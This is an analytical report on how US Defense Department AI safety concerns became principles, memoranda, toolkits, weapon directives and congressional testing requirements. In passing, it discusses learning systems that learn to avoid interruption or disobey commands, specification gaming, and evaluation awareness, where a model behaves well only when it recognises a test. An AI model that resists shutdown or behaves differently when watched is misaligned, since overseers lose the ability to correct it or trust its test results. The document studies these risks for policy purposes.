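In the supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board warned that the Pentagon's usual test methods are insufficient for some learned systems, especially those that keep learning in use. This is partly because the conditions in which such a system should work are hard to define, and partly because there may be no known right answers to compare its predictions with. The board thought full testing might be impossible when several AI systems interact. Its particular concerns included adversarial attacks and distributional shift. It said that a reliable system seems to require "specific and objective criteria/metrics",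 and that testers should also watch for a mis-specified goal.

The Pentagon already had written advice about mis-specified goals six years before Apollo Research's memorandum, though only half a sentence of it. The board's footnotes trace some of its ideas to a 2015 article by Dietterich and Horvitz, work by DeepMind's safety team, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Some of the meaning had already changed by this stage. The board cited "Concrete Problems" for distributional shift but described it as a problem for systems that keep learning, which pick up unwanted behaviour because their surroundings differ from those in training. The problem also affects systems that have stopped learning, such as Shaya's radar networks, whose training ended before they were tested and which still failed on new scenes. An official who relied on the board's definition might conclude that freezing a model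 removes the danger, although the board said elsewhere that frozen models also need new methods of verification.

On governability, the board assumed that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. It wanted designers to list possible failures in advance, including enemy manipulation, unmodelled influences, self-modification, and mistakes in how people and machines interact. It also wanted systems to detect when they had left the conditions they were built for, then ask a human for guidance or stop.

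A learning system can be hard to stop because an agent that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruption, as in Hamilton's drone story. The board cited a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that proposes keeping interruptions from affecting what the agent learns about the value of its actions. In a footnote, the board wrote that "concerns over AI systems learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable". But it did not demand a complete off switch for every system. The Pentagon already uses weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, and the board worried that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the Pentagon.

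The board gave one condition for leaving a system unused. If operators and users understand that deploying it fully may lead to unintended harmful outcomes, the Pentagon "should not use that system". The board set no numerical threshold and didn't specify who decides. This is still the closest it came to a rule for when to stop in its discussion of either principle, and the condition appears in the supporting document, not in the principles.

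### From proposal to policy

The Secretary of Defense adopted the principles on 21 February 2020. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the official list "just about identical" to the board's. The five headings are the same, but the firmer "will" replaced "should". The other changes are small, and most make the principles less specific. The adopted text appears in a later memorandum (Department of Defense, 2021).

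Under "reliable", the board had asked for a well-defined "domain of use", which became well-defined "uses" in the adopted principle. A use can be just a purpose, without the conditions that a domain includes, such as the sensor, terrain and weather. The Air Force program that Simpson described arguably never left its defined use of finding missiles, but the change of sensor angle would have taken it outside a narrowly defined domain.

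The board also wanted testers to examine "safety, security, and robustness". The adopted version replaces "robustness" with "effectiveness". Some of the original concern remains, because the Pentagon's testers already judge a system's effectiveness in the environment and against the threats they expect it to face. But robustness also concerns conditions nobody expected. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, later urged the Pentagon to adopt "robustness" as a separate term, using the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition.

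The "governable" principle lost more of its original wording. The board had asked for systems that avoid "unintended harm or disruption" and that a human or an automatic mechanism can shut down if they show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The adopted principle covers "unintended consequences" and "unintended behavior", and doesn't specify whether a human or an automatic mechanism shuts the system down. The new wording covers everything in the old, but it no longer names escalation as something engineers should look for. In escalation, two sides' machines respond to each other faster than people can follow, and an automatic cut-off matters most in that situation. The board had compared the cut-off to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices reach a set level.

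The adopted principle preserves the ability to deactivate a system but omits researchers' concern that a learning system may come to work around an off switch. A contractor could satisfy the wording by fitting a switch and showing that it works in a test.

The board had never proposed a numerical threshold, so none was lost when the Pentagon adopted its AI principles in February 2020. The board had recommended that the Pentagon's research and engineering office explore how to set reliability benchmarks, including comparisons with human performance. There was a good reason to keep numbers out of the principles themselves, which apply to all the Pentagon's AI, from office software to weapons. The board thought a system that puts nobody's life, well-being or property at risk might need little or no assurance.

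A usable threshold for a particular system would include a maximum error rate and the conditions in which it applies. Someone at a lower level had to choose both. Suppose the Army will accept a target-recognition program that misidentifies fewer than 1% of vehicles. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 299 correct answers in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Testers who saw no errors in 299 independent trials could therefore be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, but only for the conditions from which they drew the trials.

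### The 2021 memorandum and the 2022 plan

On 26 May 2021, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, reaffirmed the principles and added six "foundational tenets" for what the Pentagon now called Responsible AI, covering governance, "warfighter trust", the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce. Most of the tenets describe how the organisation should work, whereas the principles had described properties of a system.

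Testing appears under "warfighter trust", where Hicks called for a framework that combines real-time monitoring, "algorithm confidence metrics" and user feedback. Monitoring might catch a system that is operating outside its domain. The Air Force test that Simpson described later that year showed that confidence metrics help only if somebody has checked them against results.

The table sets the board's concerns beside the adopted principles and the memorandum.

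| Concern in the board's supporting document | Adopted principle, 2020 | Measure in the 2021 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in use differ from those in training | "Explicit, well-defined uses", with testing throughout the life cycle | A test framework with real-time monitoring |
| Adversarial attacks | "Security", with no type of attack named | The same framework, with no type of attack named |
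| Mis-specified goals | "Unintended behavior" | None specific to the problem |
| A learning system that avoids interruption | "The ability to disengage or deactivate" | None specific to the problem |
| Objective measures of reliability | Testing, with no measure named | Confidence metrics, with no pass mark |
| Not using a system that may cause unintended harm | None | None |

The tenet on requirements had more potential than the others. The armed forces normally state the performance a new system must achieve in requirements documents, so a maximum error rate would fit there. A senior military body, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, reviews these documents. Hicks wanted Responsible AI in all applicable requirements, including those the council approves, but the memorandum does not specify what the council should ask for.

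Hicks was much more exact about administrative tasks. The military services and more than a dozen offices had 14 days to name representatives to a Responsible AI Working Council. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor, then had 30 days to train them. The council had to deliver a report on acquisition within 120 days and a final implementation plan within 150, by 23 October 2021.

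The Pentagon issued the plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022, about eight months after that date. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes how the Pathway works. It divides the six tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigns them to particular offices. Many of the lines of effort aim to develop tools and processes for applying the principles at each stage of a system's life. The CDAO provides central guidance, while the services and agencies do most of the work and find their own people and resources. One of the first tasks they completed was appointing or hiring staff to lead on Responsible AI.

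These are real duties, but an office can complete a line of effort by writing a process or appointing a person, whether or not any system becomes more reliable. Even by that measure, the work was unfinished in 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that only three of ten authorised Responsible AI posts were filled in February, and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gave GAO's count of 29 incomplete lines of effort in April.

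### The toolkits

Project managers and contractors ultimately had to apply the principles. The first detailed help came from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, which is separate from the Defense Innovation Board. According to the unit's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*, it began trying out the principles on its own AI prototypes in March 2020. In November 2021 it published guidelines that lead developers through a series of questions.

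The CDAO drew on these guidelines for its Responsible AI Toolkit, released in November 2023. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* calls the toolkit the "cornerstone" of the Pathway and describes a six-step assessment called SHIELD. A project team sets foundations, hones its "operationalizations", improves the design, evaluates its status, logs its work and monitors the system continuously. The team also writes "statements of concern", which briefly and factually describe the project's risks, and uses them to plan remedies. A separate guide helps the team identify sources of risk. The toolkit assigns each question to the person best placed to answer it, so a manager doesn't need to know everything about a program.

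The toolkit brings back much of the detail that the principles left out. A team can name a specific failure, and when it turns a goal into something measurable, it can reintroduce a numerical threshold. The toolkit also links to more than 70 tools, mostly open-source software from outside the Pentagon. The CDAO does not endorse these tools, and staff must still get the usual approval before using them.

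The main weakness of the process is that the CDAO describes all of it as voluntary. The board had left benchmarks to the research office, Hicks left the details to a working council, and the Pathway left much of the work to the services and the toolkit. The project team therefore chooses the numerical threshold for its own system, though it has the most to lose from one that the system might fail to meet.

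MeriTalk reported that Margie Palmieri, then the deputy CDAO, simplified the subject further by asking whether the AI does what it is supposed to do, whether it avoids doing what it is not supposed to do, and whether users know how to use it appropriately. These are sensible questions, and the first two correspond fairly well to "reliable" and "governable". But they leave out how often and under what conditions the AI behaves as intended, and the Air Force program would have passed the first one on its original task.

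Each text in the chain had a different legal force. The last column gives the highest of the four levels of uptake that each text reached.

| Text | Legal force | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Board's proposal and supporting document, 2019 | None; the Pentagon could accept, change or reject the advice | Below the first level, because it was advice to the Pentagon and not the Pentagon's own text |
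| Five principles, 2020 | Official policy set by the Secretary; the principles give no named official a task or a deadline | First |
| Hicks memorandum, 2021 | An order with named offices and dates | Second for the council, the training and the plan; first for the technical concerns |
| Pathway, 2022 | A plan signed by the Deputy Secretary, with tasks for particular offices | Second for building tools and processes; partly third, since some staff exist |
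| Toolkits, from 2021 | None unless a binding text makes their use compulsory | First; partly third, since the Pentagon paid people to build them |

The text that described failures in the most technical detail therefore had no force, while the one with the most force was mainly about administration. None of the texts reached the fourth level by itself, because a voluntary assessment gives no one outside the project a result that could stop it. The board had foreseen part of this problem, and its first recommendation was to make the principles last through formal policy.

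### Trust as a reason for safety

According to GAO's summary of the Pathway, the Pentagon's stated reason for Responsible AI is that it builds trust, which overcomes hesitancy and gets AI into use sooner. A commander who can't tell when a tool will fail may leave it unused, or have staff check every answer by hand and lose the time it was meant to save. Good testing shows where the tool works, so people can rely on it there. When the CDAO released a second toolkit, for generative AI, the office's head, Radha Plumb, described it as a way to ensure that new capabilities "can be rapidly deployed".

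This framing had clear political advantages. It gave safety staff something to offer colleagues whose main aim was capability, and the CDAO used it to answer what it called a "common objection", that Responsible AI gets in the way of fighting. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), a set of slides, presents assurance as a way of "sustaining our tactical edge". The Defense Innovation Unit wrote its guidelines even though its mission is to speed up the adoption of commercial technology. The principles also survived a change of party, since Donald Trump's Defense Secretary adopted them and Joe Biden's Deputy Secretary reaffirmed them fifteen months later. These supporters repeatedly gave speed and military advantage as their reasons, though this doesn't prove that the framing won their support. It seems unlikely that a programme presented as a way to slow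 AI down would have got as far.

The argument that testing speeds adoption holds only when people trust a system less than it deserves. If a tool is right 90% of the time and analysts assume 60%, an honest test raises their trust and they use it more. If the tool is right 25% of the time but reports 90% confidence, an honest test lowers their trust and delays its use. The second test is more valuable because it prevents a bad decision, but it looks like a failure if the goal is faster adoption. A polished display or a reassuring training course can also raise trust without improving the system.

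Supporters can reply that fielding a bad system destroys trust for years, so anyone who wants lasting adoption should welcome bad news early. This reply is good when failures are visible and the responsible manager will still be in the job when they appear. It is much weaker when failures are secret or hard to distinguish from the confusion of war, or when leaders judge managers by this year's deliveries.

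The deeper problem is that safety then has no priority of its own when it slows adoption. The CDAO's officials told GAO that their Responsible AI Division was meant to accelerate adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy barriers. The same staff therefore had to scrutinise systems and remove obstacles to their adoption. That description did not specify which duty came first if a test result justified a delay.

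The board had offered a different justification in 2019, when it wrote that the Pentagon should not use a system if it could not achieve the mission ethically and responsibly. That reason applies even when stopping is slow and unpopular. But the board had also promised that its principles were not meant to restrict the Pentagon's capabilities, and later officials relied on that promise. They justified safety work mainly by speed, which left it with a weak justification when the Secretary redefined Responsible AI in a January 2026 strategy that prioritized speed.

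## Which concerns became binding rules for weapons and testing?

The CDAO's toolkit is voluntary, but teams building autonomous weapons must comply with Directive 3000.09, which is binding throughout the Pentagon. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version in November 2012, a year before researchers described adversarial examples in image networks. Hicks signed a revised version in January 2023 that added requirements specific to AI.

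### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The difference depends on how precisely the operator chooses. A missile sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, even if it finds the tanks itself. One sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the Pentagon does not count a type of vehicle as a specific group. The same recognition network could guide both missiles, but normally only the second needs approval from three senior officials.

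The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines. The 2023 version also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, which the 2012 exclusions did not mention. So a tool that recommends targets to a commander can fall outside the directive, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that this boundary is out of date. It says the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to drones makes the important decisions, so the definition should cover that software as well as the drone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update the definition rather than rewrite it completely. CSIS's wording would still apply only to software that can select and attack targets without further human action, so it could exclude a program that gives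 a commander one recommendation to approve, even if the commander has little time to question it.

### Verification, testing and retesting

All weapons within the directive's scope must go through verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. They must also go through realistic testing, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons and to weapons exempt from senior review.

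The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) said the measures it requires "will ensure" that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Since 2023, the measures need only "provide sufficient confidence" of this, and only against realistic and practicable countermeasures. The new wording is more honest, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a learned system will behave in combat. But the Pentagon did not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It also defined minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, without giving a number for those levels.

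The table shows how the 2023 version treats the technical concerns.

| Concern | What the directive requires | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Monitoring for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests; for weapons under senior review, also for changes in data inputs and use | Second |
| Adversarial examples | AI that is resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing" | Second |
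| Opacity | Technologies and data sources that relevant staff can understand, audit and explain | Second |
| Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation | Only general duties, such as looking for unanticipated behaviour and giving operators a way to deactivate the system | Neither concern appears by name |
| Evaluation awareness | Nothing | None |

The directive's definition of failure makes misalignment easy to overlook. A weapon fails if it cannot "perform as intended or designed", which is broad enough to include a system that has learned the wrong objective. But the Pentagon's examples of causes are human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and similar problems. An engineer who used these examples as a checklist would not be prompted to ask what objective the system had learned.

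The revision also made the five AI principles binding for weapons. The research and engineering office must now work with the CDAO to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements". The same office oversees research priorities, which include establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The Defense Innovation Board had left the question about numbers to this office, which now has somewhat more authority to answer it, but the directive still contains no threshold.

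The rules on retesting became more flexible. In 2012 the Pentagon required a regression test after any software change, to confirm that the change had not damaged critical safety features, and a test of each new operating state (a condition the system could be in). The 2023 version calls for the "best-available" methods instead, and much of the retesting happens "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. This flexibility suits software that changes weekly, since fully testing every small correction would be wasteful, but the rule now depends on one office having the time and staff to give those directions.

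Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data to correct unwanted behaviour. This requirement will increase the need for retesting, because retraining can fix one failure and introduce another. A team that retrains faster than it can test will eventually have to delay an update or field a partly tested network.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Most of the weapons that raise the hardest questions need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

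At the first stage, the officials examine the design and the plans. They must verify, for example, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator. At the second stage, tests must have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and a system for monitoring changes must be in place.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. This is a good rule for distribution shift, because a move from desert to forest could trigger a review even if the software has not changed. Its weakness is that "substantially" is open to interpretation. A working group advises on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when a service or agency asks.

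The 2023 version exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review, though not from testing.

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Autonomous weapons that an operator supervises, and that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles.
- Similar weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
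- Autonomous systems that use neither lethal nor physical force, and only against equipment. The 2012 version gave electronic attack as an example.

The 2023 revision added the third exemption and dropped a specific safeguard from the first. In 2012 the Pentagon required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not start choosing their own targets if they lost contact with the operator. The 2023 version of the first exemption instead depends on how the weapon is intended to function, which addresses lost contact less precisely, though jamming can easily cause it.

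The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver to remove the legal review. The 2023 version has no such exception, although other Pentagon directives still require legal reviews of weapons. Congress tightened oversight of waivers in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The text, listed in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

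Opinions of the revision differed mainly over whether the Pentagon should restrict autonomous weapons at all. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the new flowchart and working group clarified the process without adding major new limits. Paul Scharre, who annotated the text for CNAS (2023), noted that the central requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" had not changed. These views are compatible, because the directive is a procedure for approving autonomous weapons and never prohibited them.

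A review that can stop a real weapon would count as the fourth level of uptake, checking in practice, but the public can't see whether this happens. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon. Congress receives reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires these reports to cover legal reviews too.

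### The overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued the new text internally. It published the 2012 and 2023 versions, so keeping this one private would be a change of practice.

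The 2023 version is therefore the latest one that outsiders can assess, but the Pentagon has made new plans since it was issued. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a new headquarters that is to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Its mission includes building uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and it is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. If it succeeds, many more weapons will need the directive's tests and reviews.

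### The test manual and the test office

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, ordinary military users try a system in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. The National Academies committee had called for test procedures specific to AI in 2023.

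The manual matters mainly because it is a formal issuance, so programmes within its scope cannot treat it as optional. It also applies beyond weapons, since many AI-enabled systems are unarmed. Its formal status puts AI-specific procedures for operational testing at the second level.

The office behind the manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, then lost much of its staff. Congress created the office in 1983 to give itself and the Secretary of Defense an independent judgement of new weapons. In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from about 94 government staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support, and expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. He argued that the office did redundant and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

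This argument has some merit, because the military services' own test organisations run most of the trials, and a central office that repeats their work adds delay. But under Directive 3000.09 the central office sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major programmes, judges whether weapons have passed and directs much of the retesting after changes. The revised directive had increased the office's discretion two years before the cuts. With about half its former government staff and no contractors, the office must examine fewer programmes or examine them less thoroughly, unless much of its earlier work was unnecessary. The testing rules stayed at the second level, but the third level, money and people, became weaker.

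### Deadlines from Congress

Congress added further duties in the 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The table lists the sections most relevant to testing and safety.

| Section | What it provides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | The Pentagon may fund AI institutes, which can run testbeds for evaluating systems before deployment | None |
| 1512 | A security policy for AI and machine learning, followed by a report | 180 days after enactment (16 June 2026); report by 31 August 2026 |
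| 1533 | A team and a standard framework for assessing AI models, then assessments of major systems | Team by 1 June 2026; framework by 1 June 2027; assessments by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | A committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI | Committee by 1 April 2026; report by 31 January 2027 |
| 6603 | Standards for testing AI models in the intelligence agencies | None |

Section 1533 is the most important section for ordinary military AI. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reproduces its list of required contents, including performance standards, test procedures and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also set assessment levels based on the risk of each use. The Pentagon may rely on other agencies' assessments, so it could avoid repeating tests that a civilian body has already run.

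Assessment is compulsory only for "major" systems, which must meet three conditions. The system must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. At least 500 people in the Pentagon must use it each year. It must also support military operations or one of the Pentagon's other functions, which nearly every deployed system does. The number of users is a poor measure of danger. A tool that 200 staff officers use to choose targets could be exempt from this assessment because it has too few users. It could also fall outside Directive 3000.09 because it is not a weapon.

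The law requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, but it does not require the Pentagon to tell the public. Outsiders may not learn promptly, then, whether the Pentagon created the team by 1 June 2026.

Section 1535 addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which JASON had treated as remote in 2017. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the Deputy Secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead a committee that must form policy for systems more advanced than any in existence, including AGI. Lawfare notes that the act does not define AGI. The committee must consider how humans could override such systems, which makes one part of the alignment problem a legal requirement. It must meet at least every three months, and the unclassified part of its report must be public, so outsiders should be able to judge its work by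 February 2027. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

The other two sections have less force. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224* (2025) shows that the Pentagon "may" establish the institutes, so it could legally fund none of them. Section 6603 does impose a duty, but only on the intelligence agencies. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* records that these agencies must have testing standards "in proportion to risk", with benchmarks for uses such as translation and object recognition. An Air Force programme office would not have to follow these standards, even if it used a detector similar to one that an intelligence agency uses on satellite images.

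ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers a security policy. The policy is likely to help most with tampering and least with a model that has learned the wrong goal. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a related measure, section 1534, which requires a task force to write standard requirements for AI sandboxes across the Pentagon.

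For fiscal year 2027, a subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee proposes both a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), reported in May, would have the intelligence director review how agencies use AI to support targeting, including some software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. A separate bill in the U.S. Congress, dated June 2026, covers the Pentagon's AI contracts and defines autonomous weapons almost exactly as the directive does. All three are proposals, and such provisions often change or disappear before a final act. The reporting programme would be the most useful for safety, because incident reports reveal failures missed in testing.

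### How many tests are enough?

Both the directive and the 2026 act leave the amount of testing to officials. Basic statistics gives them a minimum. The calculation that required 299 error-free trials for a 1% limit works for any failure rate p and any number n of independent trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so they need about 4,700 trials in total.

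This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers collect 3,000 images from only 100 scenes. If the network's success depends mainly on the scene, they have closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%.

The trials must also represent actual use, and under distribution shift they do not. Suppose a weapon just meets the standard of 1 failure in 1,000 under test conditions, but 5% of its engagements take place in conditions the testers did not include. If it fails 20% of the time there, its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 11 in 1,000, which is 11 times the standard. A 20% failure rate is not especially pessimistic, since Shaya's radar network misidentified 77% of vehicles in new surroundings.

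Testers can reduce this problem by adding forests, snow and unusual angles to their trials. Evaluation awareness is harder to fix because the test itself is what differs from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, running 30,000 trials instead of 3,000 will not make the results less misleading. Testers could discard every trial in which the model mentions being tested. GPT-6 Astra showed such awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, and discarding that share of 3,000 trials would leave 1,767 and raise the bound to about 1.7 in 1,000. That bound would still be too low, because models do not always mention it when they recognise a test. The problem mainly affects systems built on language models, since a simple image detector in a missile is unlikely to be able to recognise a test.

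Replacing models frequently also weakens the evidence, because 3,000 perfect trials of one model don't show that its replacement is equally reliable. The new model may be better on average and still fail in situations where the old one didn't. Under the Pentagon's target of deploying new frontier models within 30 days of public release, a team with no earlier results to rely on would have to complete 100 trials a day. That is easy for a text-based planning tool with automatic scoring, but impossible in practice for live missile firings. Simulations can replace some of the live trials if engineers have checked them against real ones. Results from the old model also provide some evidence if the new one is similar, but testers have to show that it is.

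### Military safety thresholds and foundation models

Older military standards provide one benchmark for how low a failure rate should be. MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety, requires engineers to list hazards and rate each one by severity and probability. Any hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic". On the standard's sample numerical scale, a catastrophic hazard is a high risk if its probability over an item's life is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 ("occasional"), a serious risk if it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million ("remote"), and a medium risk if it is lower than that ("improbable").

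For a munition that flies once, one trial roughly equals the item's life, so 3,000 trials without a failure would only just move a lethal hazard from high risk to serious risk. Reaching the "improbable" rating by testing alone would take about 3 million trials. In practice, engineers combine tests with analysis and physical safeguards, such as a barrier that prevents a warhead from arming too early.

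The standard treats software differently, on the grounds that the probability of a software failure is too hard to estimate. Engineers look instead at how much control the software has. If it acts autonomously and a mistake could kill, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and do in-depth safety testing. If they do not complete this work, they must treat the software's contribution as a high risk. Analysing code is much less informative for a neural network, because a team can review every line of the surrounding program and still not know when the network will misclassify a bus as a launcher.

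Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the Pentagon and its suppliers are accepting foundation models (large general-purpose models) without holding them to such thresholds. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They contend that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and given them weaker meanings. A developer can then claim to have done safety work without showing that the chance of a dangerous failure is below an accepted limit.

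Khlaaf and Myers West begin their history with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed a maximum risk of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. He also thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let the public and its representatives decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that AI developers have taken over that decision, citing competition with China as justification. They add that unreliable systems would give an opponent more weaknesses to exploit, so lower standards could deprive the United States of the advantage it was seeking.

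The argument is strongest on evidence. A foundation model has no fixed purpose, so nobody can list all its hazards in advance, and a high benchmark score does not show how often it would fail at a particular military task. The argument is weaker if it treats MIL-STD-882E as a fixed pass mark. The standard determines how senior an official must be to accept a given risk, and the Pentagon can field a high-risk system if a sufficiently senior official signs off. Those officials work within the Pentagon, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic deliberation. The directive applies the standard to weapons, so a chatbot that drafts supply orders would not come under it in the same way.

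Defenders of faster adoption can reply that risk depends on use. The same language model might summarise maintenance records in one office and recommend targets in another, and only the second use needs the kind of evidence required for a weapon. Congress took this view in sections 1533 and 6603, and the Defense Innovation Board had said something similar in 2019. The approach is sensible as long as someone notices when the use changes. An officer who uses a model to summarise reports can ask it to rank targets the same afternoon, without installing new software or doing anything else that would alert a safety office.

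The other part of the reply is that officials should compare a system with the alternative, not with perfection. Suppose analysts misidentify 4% of vehicles when working alone and 2% when using an AI tool. Under a strict limit of 1 error in 1,000, the Pentagon would reject the tool and make twice as many mistakes as it would with it. In war, soldiers and civilians may also die if the military keeps using a less accurate method while it waits for a better system.

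Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a threshold because AI systems fail in ways unlike human mistakes and harder to predict. This is a serious objection to comparing averages. A hundred analysts will usually make different mistakes, and one may catch another's, whereas a hundred copies of a model can all make the same mistake on the same day, especially if an enemy has found the input that causes it. The 2% in the example might be scattered errors in ordinary conditions, or almost no errors for months and then hundreds in one night.

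Comparing a machine-learning system with people is still the right approach when a commander must choose between them for a job today. But the comparison has to cover changed conditions and enemy interference, and the worst plausible results as well as the average. It also needs a measured failure rate for the people, which armed forces seldom publish.

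## How does United States policy now weigh speed against safety?

Presidents and defence secretaries decide how much time officials may spend on careful comparisons, and their instructions changed twice in 2026. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was the greater danger. In June President Donald Trump restored some general safety requirements but cancelled the more detailed rules that Joe Biden had issued.

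### The rules of October 2024

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. The memorandum warns that without "responsible speed" the country could lose ground to its competitors, but it also gives agencies nine kinds of risk to manage. One is poor performance by systems used "for purposes outside the scope of their training set", which is a form of distribution shift. Another is deliberate manipulation by foreign states. The list does not include pursuit of the wrong objective, although the memorandum's definition of AI safety does cover the "unintended behavior of AI models".

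Biden asked the AI Safety Institute, the civilian body since renamed CAISI, to test at least two frontier models before their release if the developers agreed. Among other things, the institute was to check whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself. The agency that wanted a model, not the institute, remained responsible for judging whether it suited military use.

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued the same day, set out the working rules and banned nine uses of AI. Most of the bans protected people's rights, but two concerned the conduct of war. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

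A second group of uses, called "high-impact", was allowed with conditions. It included any AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger safety, rights or national security. Weapons stayed under Directive 3000.09, but a tool that recommends targets to a commander would probably have met this definition. The framework therefore covered much of the decision-support software that the directive leaves out.

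Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to document how the system might fail and test it in a realistic setting. If the tests did not confirm that it would work as intended, the agency "should not use the AI system". The Defense Innovation Board had proposed a similar condition in 2019, but only as advice. Biden's officials included it in a binding text, which put realistic testing at the second level of uptake for high-impact systems.

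An agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices for a particular system for up to a year at a time. The officer had to justify each waiver in writing and report it to the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon also had to publish the number of its waivers every year.

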